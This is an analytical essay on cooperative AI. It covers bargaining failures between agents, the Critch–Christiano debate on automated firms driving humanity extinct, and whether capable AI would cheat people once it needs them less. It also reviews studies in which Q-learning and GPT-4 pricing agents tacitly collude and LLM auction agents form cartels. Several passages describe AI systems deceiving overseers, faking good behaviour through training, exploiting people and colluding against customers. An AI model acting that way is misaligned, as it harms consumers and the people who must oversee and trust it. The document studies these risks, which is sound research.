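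The countries can settle as long as Norland's estimate of its own chances exceeds Merrow's estimate of Norland's chances by no more than their combined losses from fighting. Smaller losses therefore make it easier for a disagreement about those chances to lead to war. Here the gap was 0.3 and the combined losses were 0.2. If each side's losses had been 0.2, Norland would have accepted 0.7, Merrow would have conceded up to 0.8, and they would have reached a deal.

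### Private information

Two agents who disagree this much may still not share what they know, because each may have reason to hide information about its own strength or willingness to fight. An agent that does not know how strong its opponent is may rationally risk a war, even though its beliefs are reasonable.

Suppose Merrow has either a strong fleet, which gives Norland a 0.4 chance of winning, or a weak one, which gives Norland a 0.8 chance. Merrow's agent knows which, but Norland's agent rightly considers the two equally likely, and it can make one final offer. A strong Merrow could get 0.5 by fighting, and a weak Merrow could get 0.1. If Norland's agent offers 0.5, Merrow will accept in either case, and Norland keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.1, a weak Merrow will accept, leaving Norland with 0.9, but a strong Merrow will fight, leaving Norland with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The low offer is therefore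 worth 0.6 to Norland on average, compared with 0.5 for the high offer, so a faithful agent makes the low offer even though it leads to war half the time.

Merrow would claim to have a strong fleet whether or not it did, so Norland's agent has no reason to believe the claim. Proof would solve this problem, and Clifton notes that in some games everyone reveals what they know simply because they can prove it. But if the fleet is strong because of a secret technology, showing Norland how it works might destroy the advantage. Merrow would need Norland to promise not to use what it learned, and Norland would need a way to make that promise binding.

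### Inability to commit

Agents who know everything about each other can still fight if neither can believe the other's promises. The dispatchers at the loading bay were in this position. A shift in power can also lead such agents to fight.

Suppose the fishing ground yields 1 a year for three years, and whoever wins a war takes all the remaining yield. Norland's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, but Merrow is building ships, so it will be only 0.2 from next year on. Attacking now is worth 3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.7 to Norland and leaves Merrow with 3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both would do better under a peace that gave Norland 1.8 over the three years and Merrow 1.2.

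But even if Merrow gives up the whole of the first year's catch, Norland needs more than 0.7 from the other two years to do better than by attacking. By then Merrow will be able to get 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 of the remaining 2 by fighting, so it will leave Norland at most 0.5. Norland's agent therefore attacks, because peace is worth at most 1.5 to Norland and attacking is worth 1.7.

Merrow's agent would be willing to promise to be generous later. Norland cannot believe that promise because the agent is faithful to Merrow, and next year Merrow will be better off if the agent breaks it. Making the agent more loyal would make the problem worse, unless Merrow itself cares about keeping its word.

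Clifton also gives the example of a holy site that two countries cannot divide. They might prefer drawing lots to fighting over it. But the loser of the draw has no reason to hand over the site unless something binds it to accept the result.

Advanced AI systems might be much better than people at solving both problems. They could, for instance, let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. An agent that stops to build such a transparent successor may fall behind its rivals. AI systems might also be able to start wars before they can redesign themselves. And some facts about a very complex system, such as how it would behave in a crisis, may be impossible to verify without running enormous simulations.

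He adds that a partial improvement might do more harm than good. If agents become somewhat better at making binding commitments, they may make more threats and then have to carry some of them out.

### Miscoordination

Now suppose that nothing is secret and any treaty will hold. Both agents know that Norland's chance of winning is 0.6. They still have to agree on one division between 0.5 and 0.7, and each prefers a different one.

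Suppose also that each agent, before hearing from the other, can bind itself to a hard demand that leaves the other side just 0.01 better off than if they fought. If neither agent does this, they meet in the middle and Norland gets 0.6. If only Norland's agent does, Norland gets 0.69, and if only Merrow's does, Norland gets 0.51. If both do, the demands are incompatible, and the resulting war is worth 0.5 to Norland.

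Let *q* be the chance that Merrow's agent makes a hard demand. Norland can expect 0.69(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* from making one too, and 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.51*q* from holding back. Making the demand is better whenever *q* is below 0.9, and the same is true for Merrow. So if each agent thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of making a hard demand, both will make one and they will go to war, even though both sides would have preferred many of the available deals.

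Clifton points out that agents that are better at proving things and keeping promises still face this problem, because each must choose its commitments while unsure of the other's. It could help for an agent to commit to a demand but add that, if the two sides' demands clash, it will try a second round of bargaining under different rules.

### Different ideas of fairness

Asking only for what is fair may not prevent such clashes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that agents may disagree about what is fair. In its simplest example, two agents each choose between two options, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose the first option, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each.

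Suppose two agents get nothing unless they agree on an option. The first option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. A utilitarian, who wants the highest total, prefers the first option because 5 is more than 4. An egalitarian, who wants the worse-off agent to do as well as possible, prefers the second because 2 is more than 1. Under a third principle, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the agents maximise the product of their payoffs. They do this by tossing a coin between the options, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, a product of 4.5, whereas either option alone gives a product of 4. All three principles are impartial, in that the choice would be the same if the agents swapped places. Yet if one agent is utilitarian, the other is egalitarian, and each sticks to its principle, they get nothing because they can't agree.

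Different impartial principles sometimes lead to the same choice. If one option gave two parties payoffs of 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial principle would accept a coin toss. If the payoffs were instead 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, none would recommend the second option. Disagreement arises when the situation is lopsided and there is a reasonable case for each option.

Stastny and colleagues tested this by training agents through trial and error and then pairing them with partners they had not trained with. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, new partners typically cooperated. In two games with several competing ways to cooperate, agents did slightly worse with new partners that followed the same standard of fairness and much worse with those that followed a different one. In one of these games, which involved collecting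 coins on a grid, some agents treated their partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

Agents did better if they accepted several standards of fairness and switched when they noticed that their partner was following a different one. When at least one agent was flexible, coordination failed only if they shared no acceptable standard. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up accepting the stubborn agent's terms. A principal therefore has some reason to make its agent flexible to avoid ending up without a deal, but also some reason to make it stubborn to get better terms.

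These games were small, and the agents, unlike language models, could not talk to each other. But they knew each other's payoffs, which negotiators in real disputes often do not. Outside these games, too, an agent can adopt its principal's idea of fairness perfectly and still fail to reach a deal with an agent that has done the same for someone else.

### Preferences that favour conflict

An agent might also fight because it likes to see the other side lose. Suppose Norland's and Merrow's agents each count any loss to the other country as a gain half as large for their own. The range of settlements that both prefer to fighting then shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63, so a disagreement about Norland's chances can start a war when it is only a third as large as before. If the agents count the other country's losses as equally large gains, the range shrinks to the single point 0.6.

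Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful or unforgiving that it prefers fighting to every possible deal, but milder spite is easier to imagine. If developers keep whichever system does best *relative to its opponents*, a system can succeed by harming the others, much as evolution can favour spite in animals. A system might also copy people who negotiate more aggressively than they would endorse on reflection. A taste for risk also makes an agent more inclined to fight, because it is more willing to gamble on winning.

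Alignment helps most with conflict caused by spite. If Norland does not want its agent to be spiteful, a spiteful agent is misaligned, and fixing its values removes the spite. But private information, the inability to commit and miscoordination can all lead to war even between agents with exactly the values their principals wanted.

### Conflicts that no principal would endorse

An aligned agent can ask its principal before starting a war. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers whether this safeguard makes research on preventing conflict redundant. The paper focuses on *unendorsed* conflict, which results from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after suitable reflection. If a government wants a war and its agent starts one, the problem lies with the government.

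Intent-aligned systems can get into an unendorsed conflict only if two things go wrong. First, a system lacks some skill it needs for cooperation or misunderstands what its principal wants in a dispute. Second, consulting the principal fails to correct the problem. The system might misunderstand something straightforward, such as how bad a war would be, or how the principal would want to think through a difficult bargain.

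Clifton and colleagues describe several ways consultation could fail. People might make the decisive mistake early, by choosing a design that cannot prove its intentions or bind itself to a treaty, and there may be no good options left by the time anyone asks about going to war. An AI system might unintentionally distort its principal's judgement as they talk, so that she approves something she would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave the people in charge unable to intervene.

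*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* adds that AI systems could act too quickly for people to settle disputes in the usual ways. Since people disagree, systems aligned with different people will have different aims. The post argues that only a process run by humans can resolve these conflicts, because nobody would accept one run by someone else's AI. The point about speed is plausible, but the argument does not show that humans must run the process. People often accept an arbitrator they did not choose alone, and two governments might agree on an AI arbitrator if both could inspect it.

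Alignment might also be *unnecessary* for reducing the risk of conflict. Suppose developers train two AI security systems, each guarding a vault, and always keep the one that earns more approval from its overseers. Either system can win by doing its own job well or by making the other do badly. The developers may not know what goal the winner has acquired, since several goals could explain its success. But they can predict that training will favour a system that harms its rival, and they can remove this pressure by judging each system on its own results.

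This would work only while training still shapes the system's goals. A system that has acquired its own goals might behave well simply to get through training. Clifton and colleagues accept that such a system's behaviour would be hard to steer.

Clifton and colleagues also take seriously the objection that this research can wait because aligned AI assistants, if people succeed in building them, could work out how to bargain much faster than researchers can now. They conclude that today's researchers should concentrate on problems that cannot be postponed, such as stopping early systems from making disastrous commitments. They identify ways aligned systems could fight but do not estimate how likely these are, and they expect most real disagreement to be about the probabilities.

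### Critch's automated firms

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which competition gradually pushes people out of the economy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software that does the work of managers. Those that do not automate fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies trade with one another faster than human banks can handle, and switch to digital currencies that auditors cannot follow. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can easily bring a legal case against them. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not, and humanity dies out.

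In one of Critch's other versions, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate too, and countries loosen their regulations to attract business. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to compete remains, whichever company or machine takes each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still gets there. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity and making the environment less competitive.

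Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of intent alignment, replied in the comments that the firms in the story were plainly misaligned. He asked why a firm's software would maximise production if it were trying to do what the shareholders wanted. An aligned AI chief executive, he argued, would tell the board what was happening and, if oxygen ran short, would work as hard to secure air for its shareholders as to build factories. He thought that aligning each system well with its own user would basically resolve the problems in these stories.

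Critch answered that a program might start out well aligned and check in regularly with its board. But the check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the program to stop them, even though the program warns that its decisions will get worse. Every board wishes the others would keep their check-ins, but they cannot reach an agreement. Critch therefore expects firms to align their systems well enough to compete, which may not be well enough for humanity to survive. He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, noting that 0.9999 is very close to 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

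Christiano considers a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants a standard example of misalignment. The two men partly disagreed about what "misalignment" means. A program that obeys its board's order to stop checking in is, in one sense, doing what the board wants. But Christiano is surely right that an aligned program would know, without a meeting, that its shareholders want to stay alive.

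Another commenter pointed out that a company's usual goal is to raise its share price, which is not the same as benefiting its shareholders. A shareholder may get richer while the company poisons her water. Christiano's reply to Critch therefore works only if AI systems are aligned with what shareholders want overall, and a board that worries only about its competitors might never ask for that.

### How much does it cost to look after people?

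The two also disagreed about how far a firm that cares for people would fall behind one that does not. Christiano thought it would fall behind very little. Suppose one investor reinvests 95 per cent of her income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, which would still leave her vastly richer than when she started. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his case.

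Critch replied that if the ruthless firms grow even slightly faster, other people can gain influence most easily by copying or investing in them, so those firms eventually dominate. He thought the parts of rival economies focused only on production might cooperate with one another more easily than the societies they belong to. Christiano asked for a concrete example, questioning why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese one when selling them would be better for both the manufacturer and America. Critch suggested that monopolies might agree to charge one another lower prices, and left fuller answers for a later post.

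Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would let things go so far. A few powers control much of the world economy and even more of the AI industry. If aligned advisers warned them that competition was about to kill everyone, including their leaders, they would have a strong reason to make a deal and would be few enough to reach one. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on controlling their technology and cause human extinction this century.

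One commenter suggested that aligned systems could still start a war if they were bad at bargaining. Two military systems might make hair-trigger threats, each sincerely telling its government that this was the best strategy, and then fight too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman thought governments were unlikely to give irreversible control to systems that were so bad at foreseeing disaster. The commenter's scenario is close to one that Clifton and colleagues later analysed. It is a better example of alignment failing to bring cooperation than the automated firms are, because both systems really are trying to help their governments.

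### What each side conceded, and what would settle the matter

Each man conceded a good deal. Christiano agreed that the world would be safer if people could reach more mutually beneficial deals, and that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Critch said that cooperation was not the whole problem and accepted that the firms in his example were imperfectly aligned. He saw the task as cooperating on alignment, which requires being good at both cooperation and alignment. He wanted new researchers to consider working on cooperation, but he was not asking Christiano to give up alignment. They did not settle how well aligned a system has to be before a company will release it.

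Christiano is more convincing about these particular stories, since it is hard to see how every firm could serve its shareholders well while all the shareholders suffocate. But his reply does not show that firms will invest in good alignment when their competitors do not. He accepted a trade-off between alignment and other goals, and argued that progress on alignment would improve the choices firms make. That could be true even if competition still pushed firms to accept less alignment than they would all prefer.

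Work since 2025 has supported Critch's general point more than his story. Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn about agents with different principals, and Dube (2026) gives the example of the loyal stag hunters. Both concern what can happen when aligned agents interact, which is a separate question from how far competition will weaken alignment in real firms.

To answer this question, researchers could measure how much speed or profit a company loses by supervising its AI systems. If the loss is small, Christiano's optimism looks reasonable. If it is large, they could check company records to see whether companies stop supervising their systems when a rival does. An experiment could also give AI agents different principals and vary only how well each agent is aligned. If the better-aligned agents warned their principals about a harmful race, proposed a way out and kept to it, that would support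 Christiano. If they gave the same warnings but raced anyway, Critch would have the stronger case for working on bargaining directly.

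## Whether skill at cooperating gives an AI system reason to treat people well

Suppose an AI system doesn't care about people but is excellent at making agreements and keeping them. It might still treat people well because it gains more by cooperating with them than by cheating them. If so, improving AI systems' skill at cooperating would solve part of the alignment problem. This argument has a long history in economics and moral philosophy, and it is correct under certain conditions. It is unclear whether those conditions would hold between people and a very capable AI system.

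### Why a selfish machine might keep its word

The two delivery firms could keep cooperating because they expected to meet at the loading bay again, and neither dispatcher had to care about the other firm. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Reciprocity can therefore succeed even for a program whose only goal is a high score.

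Reputation extends the argument to people the AI system will meet only once. Dafoe and colleagues describe a reputation as a valuable asset that its owner can put up as collateral. Suppose an AI system deals with ten people a day. As at the loading bay, it gets 3 from each person while both cooperate, 5 from anyone it cheats, and 1 from anyone who no longer trusts it. Cheating one person brings a one-time gain of 2. If all ten hear about it and stop trusting the system, it loses 2 × 10 = 20 on every later day. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the system cared very little about the future.

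The philosopher David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality itself from rational self-interest. He compared two kinds of agent. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A "constrained maximiser" keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better because others can partly tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, and will offer a constrained maximiser deals they would not offer a cheat. On this view, it is rational to become an agent that keeps its word, and the constraints of morality are the ones rational agents would agree to.

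Whether honesty is the better strategy depends largely on how well agents can judge one another's character. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers (honest agents) and half are straightforward maximisers (cheats). When two honest agents meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and get 3 each. When an honest agent meets a cheat, it is fooled with probability *q*, and then the cheat gets 5 and the honest agent gets 0. In every other case, both agents get 1. On average, an honest agent gets 1 + *p* − *q*/2 and a cheat gets 1 + 2*q*, so honest agents do better only if *p* is more than two and a half times *q*. If honest agents recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, cheats must fool them less than 32 per cent of the time.

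An AI system that people can read fairly well would have a selfish reason to be honest. But if it could imitate honesty much better than people could detect the imitation, it would do better by cheating, and skill at communicating could easily give it that ability.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that human morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. In 2019 he and his colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven cooperative behaviours, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. The records contained 962 moral judgements of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. If Curry is right, an AI system that has mastered cooperation has already learned much of what people mean by morality.

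But an AI system might know all of this and not care. Guilt and gratitude make people keep to these solutions even when they could profit by cheating, and a machine might work out the solutions without anything like those feelings. Curry's list also includes bravery and loyalty to one's group, which have helped people in wars against other groups.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika suggest that cooperative AI systems could also work together to regulate systems with bad goals and restrain any that seek power. A single system that tried to take over would then face resistance from other AI systems as well as from people. They rate cooperative AI as highly important and neglected, but think progress on it will be hard.

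### What happens when the machine needs people less

All of these arguments give the machine a reason to cooperate by pointing to something it would otherwise lose. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how strong that reason is. Let T be what the machine gets on a day when it cheats a cooperative partner, R what it gets when both cooperate, and P what it gets once cooperation has broken down. Let *d* be the weight it puts on tomorrow relative to today. If people respond to a first breach by never cooperating again, keeping faith is at least as good as cheating when

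R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what the machine gains by cheating today, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops from the day it cheats to the days after. With the loading-bay payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, as before.

Suppose an AI system runs a factory in a small town. The townspeople repair its equipment and supply its electricity, and if they refused to work with it, it would make only 1 a day. The system then buys robots that can do most of the repairs and builds its own power station, so without the town it would now make 2.8 a day. The threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. If the system values tomorrow at 0.8 of today, it now has good reason to cheat the town, although it previously had good reason to treat the town fairly. Its goals and patience are the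 same, and it is no worse at cooperating.

If the system could make 3 a day by itself, the threshold would be 1, so no system that values tomorrow even slightly less than today would cooperate. If it could make more than 3, it would rather not deal with the town at all, even on a day when it had no chance to cheat.

The threshold also rises if people are slow to notice that they have been cheated. If they detect each breach with probability *m* and carry on cooperating when they miss one, then with the original payoffs the machine has reason to keep cooperating only if *d* is at least 1/(1 + *m*). If people catch one breach in ten, the threshold is again about 0.91. A machine that can hide what it does therefore has about as little reason to cooperate as one that can manage without people.

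Reputation is also a weaker safeguard than it seemed. The system with ten partners would lose heavily by cheating one of them. But if it cheats all ten on the same day, it gains 2 × 10 = 20 at once and loses 20 a day afterwards, so the threshold goes back up to 0.5. Even if all its partners report years of honest service, it could still cheat them once it no longer needs them.

A defender of the argument could reply that an AI system that expects to meet stronger systems one day might treat people well to show those systems that it does not exploit the weak. This is possible, but it works only if the stronger systems find out how it treated people and would hold mistreatment against it. They might have no more reason to care about people than the factory has to care about the town.

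In each of these cases, people are safe because of what they can offer or withhold. Alignment is meant to keep them safe even when they can do neither. If the client ran out of money, her sister would go on painting but the decorator would not. Similarly, a factory that valued the townspeople's welfare would not start cheating them because it had built a power station.

The selfish reason to cooperate is still useful. Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and customers, and while they do, even a badly aligned system has something to lose by not cooperating. People could try to preserve this dependence, for instance by keeping control of power supplies. But the incentive is weakest for very capable systems, whose misalignment would do the most damage, because they are better able to manage without people.

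### Exclusion and coercion

Parties to an agreement may treat one another well and still harm people outside it, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. Online reputation systems help both honest strangers and criminals on the dark web to trade. Firms may work together to extract money from the public without producing anything more. Greater unity within a country can endanger its neighbours. Societies therefore forbid many kinds of cooperation, such as sharing answers in an exam.

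The skills that help an AI system cooperate with people are also useful for coercing and deceiving them. An agent that understands what others want can find a deal that suits them, or find their weak points. To be believed when it is honest, it has to learn what makes messages believable, which would also help it lie.

The ability to make binding commitments can also help or harm people, because it makes both promises and threats credible. Suppose an AI system controls a village's water supply. If it cut off the water, the village would lose 8 and the system would lose 1. If the system cannot bind itself, the villagers may reasonably ignore a threat to do this, because carrying it out would leave the system worse off. If it can bind itself, it can demand almost 8 and expect the villagers to comply. The same ability would have let Merrow make Norland a binding promise of a generous share of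 next year's fish.

Dafoe and colleagues do not think researchers can simply remove the coercive skills. Contracts work partly because anyone who breaks them can be punished, and competition between groups has been one of the main ways their members have learned to cooperate. Some tools may favour cooperation, though. A listener can ignore a channel that carries only talk if it proves useless, and a contract that binds several parties may be harder to abuse than one party's power to bind itself.

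They are optimistic on balance, and hypothesize that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off. Their first reason is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to others is a side effect that will often be smaller. They also expect improvements in coercive skill to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and end up evenly matched. Finally, larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic ones throughout history, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states.

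These arguments are reasonable when the improvements are widely shared. But if AI systems get much better at cooperating and people do not, the AI systems gain an advantage, as a chess player does when only one of the two trains. The historical argument also provides little evidence about those outside the larger structure. Many of the peoples whom growing states absorbed had no say in it.

### If AI systems are very good at cooperating with one another

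In private correspondence, Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. If it is true, the wars between faithful agents that Clifton describes become less likely, since such systems would find ways to prove what they know and to bind themselves to treaties. But the hypothesis is about ability, so it doesn't imply that these systems would include people in their agreements.

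Suppose two AI systems run farms on a river that a village also uses. If the systems and the village share the water and the work, together they produce 12 units a day. The two systems can also take all the water and farm without the villagers. No other arrangement produces anything. If the systems are bad at working together, they produce only 4 units without the village, so the villagers can demand up to 8 of the 12. If the systems are good at working together, they produce 10 without the village and will accept no less than that in total, which leaves the villagers with at most 2.

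Better cooperation between the machines has cut the most that the villagers can get from 8 to 2, although the machines are no more hostile than before. If they improve further and can produce 12 by themselves, they have no reason to leave the villagers anything. That result would be Pareto-optimal, because giving the villagers any water would make one of the machines worse off. Cooperation among AI systems also increases what each of them can get without people, which raises the threshold in the factory example.

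Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage does not cover those who have nothing to contribute, including, he said, animals and some disabled people. He did add a rule that bargainers may not improve their starting positions by making others worse off, which would forbid the machines from taking the villagers' water before negotiating. But on his account, rational agents accept this rule because they want to make agreements with the people it protects, and machines that no longer need the villagers would not have that reason to accept it.

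The idea that cooperative AI systems would police the others runs into the same problem. Suppose people pay two AI systems 3 each to help restrain a third. The third offers them 4 each from what all three could take if they joined forces. Skill at forming coalitions helps whichever side makes the better offer. People can rely on the two systems only if they have a reason to refuse the third's offer, such as concern for people or a commitment they cannot break.

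### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate way for groups of AI systems to go wrong. In their scheme, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises it, miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, while collusion is cooperation in a setting where agents should not cooperate. This affects the choice of remedy, because better communication and stronger commitments can prevent miscoordination and conflict but make collusion worse.

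The best evidence comes from pricing. When two shops sell similar goods, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which keeps prices down. If both keep prices high, they make more money and their customers pay for it. For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which a high price counts as cooperating. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements to keep prices high, so programs that learn to do this without an agreement are a problem for regulators.

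Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether such programs would. They simulated a market with two firms, each of which left its prices to a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program could charge any of 15 prices and remembered only what the two firms had charged last time. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run value of each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. After each round it updated one of them:

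new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + *d* × value of its best price next round)

α controls how fast the program learns, and *d* is again the weight on the future, set at 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest estimates. They had no information about the market at the start and could not send each other messages.

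Calvano and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is the profit firms make under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit they would make if a monopolist owned both. Across all the learning settings they tried, the programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the setting they studied most closely, the average over 1,000 runs was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, a slower decline than in most experiments with people.

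High prices do not prove collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues waited until both programs had settled on their prices and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

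These programs had learned reciprocity, the behaviour that was supposed to make a selfish machine treat people well. They reciprocated with each other, and the simulated customers, who could not retaliate, paid more.

The programs also stopped cooperating when it was no longer profitable. Calvano and colleagues calculate that, with permanent retaliation, firms in this market can sustain the monopoly price only if *d* is at least about 0.4. When they lowered *d* to 0.35, the programs' score fell to 0.16, and much of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. (The score rose slightly at still lower values, probably because changing *d* also changes how well the programs learn.) Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. A factory with no concern for the town would similarly stop cooperating once its own power station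 was running.

The main doubt about these results was whether they mattered outside a simulation. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, and no real market stays unchanged for that long.

However, Hammond and colleagues' case studies of collusion include some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Economists led by Stephanie Assad inferred from price data which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This fits collusion, although the researchers could not inspect the software itself.

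### Language models that set prices

Language models need no long training period in the market because they already have broad knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the two-firm experiment with GPT-4 setting each firm's prices. In each of 300 rounds, the model received its own costs, the prices both firms had charged in the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand depended on price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or even that its competitor was a machine.

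Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily have written either set without intending to cheat anyone.

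One possible reason is that agents with the first set of instructions wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of each run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by roughly the same amount. The effect is modest, but it shows that what the agents wrote about price wars influenced what they charged.

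The agents also tended to follow their competitor's price up or down. A competitor's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the agent's next price under the first set of instructions and 0.02 under the second. This is weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues had, because it comes from correlations in ordinary play. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" more loosely, for any case where learning programs reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to.

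In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, set to a high level of reasoning. They also report that the pattern persists when there is random noise, when demand differs between the firms, and when the firms use different pricing agents. In a separate simulation published in Stanford Computational Antitrust, Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann also found that language models kept prices above competitive levels without being instructed to.

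Agents can divide a market as well as fix prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. Without communicating, the firms came to specialise in different goods, so each faced less competition. The paper also cites work on shopping assistants in which online platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the assistants' biases, which harmed the people using them.

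If agents can talk, they may collude openly. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and agree on minimum prices, though nobody had suggested it. One seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut. But the instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit and to think of itself purely as an algorithm for carrying out trades, which may have discouraged it from considering whether price-fixing was legal.

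It is still unclear how often this would happen in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies pair identical or nearly identical agents. Real firms use different models, write their own instructions, update their systems at different times and know different things about their customers. These differences could make it harder to settle on a high price. Fish and colleagues tested some of them and still found high prices, but their markets were simple, and real ones also have new competitors and customers who shop around.

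Fish and colleagues also consider a merchant who has no wish to overcharge anyone. She asks her language model whether it would lead her to collude with other sellers. When they put this question to ChatGPT in October 2024, the answer was no, with a note that such arrangements were unethical and illegal in many places. Her competitors might ask the same question and get the same answer, and their customers could still end up paying close to monopoly prices. Each model would be doing what its merchant had asked, and making the models better at cooperating with each other could only help keep prices high. Unless the merchants' instructions or the models' own aims gave some weight to customers' losses, protecting customers would be left to regulators, who would have no agreement between the firms to point to.

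## What language models do when cooperation is tested

The pricing agents cooperated at their customers' expense. Researchers have also tested language models in social dilemmas, mostly the prisoner's dilemma and similar games from experimental economics. One question is whether more capable models cooperate more. If so, some failures of cooperation might disappear as models improve. Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether they do, largely because researchers set up their games differently.

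### Twenty-five models and ten tests of cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The models made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games test cooperation. Four of these are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with the same payoffs as the loading bay. Three are public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. The pot grows and is split equally, so each player gains by letting others pay. The prompts label the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and give the number of rounds, usually ten.

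The models behaved much alike when they had to compete, coordinate or think several steps ahead, but they differed widely in how often they cooperated. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma. Affonso measures how much the models differed by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for thinking ahead, and the rates in the paper give about 0.52 for cooperation.

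Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then train it further to behave as they want, a stage called post-training. Affonso suggests that the models may compete alike because the text they learn from probably contains much the same mathematics and game theory, and that their cooperation may vary because post-training methods differ more. This is plausible, but Affonso acknowledges that comparing finished models cannot establish the cause. The models also differ in size and in the text used to train them. A better test would take one model after the first stage and post-train copies of it in different ways.

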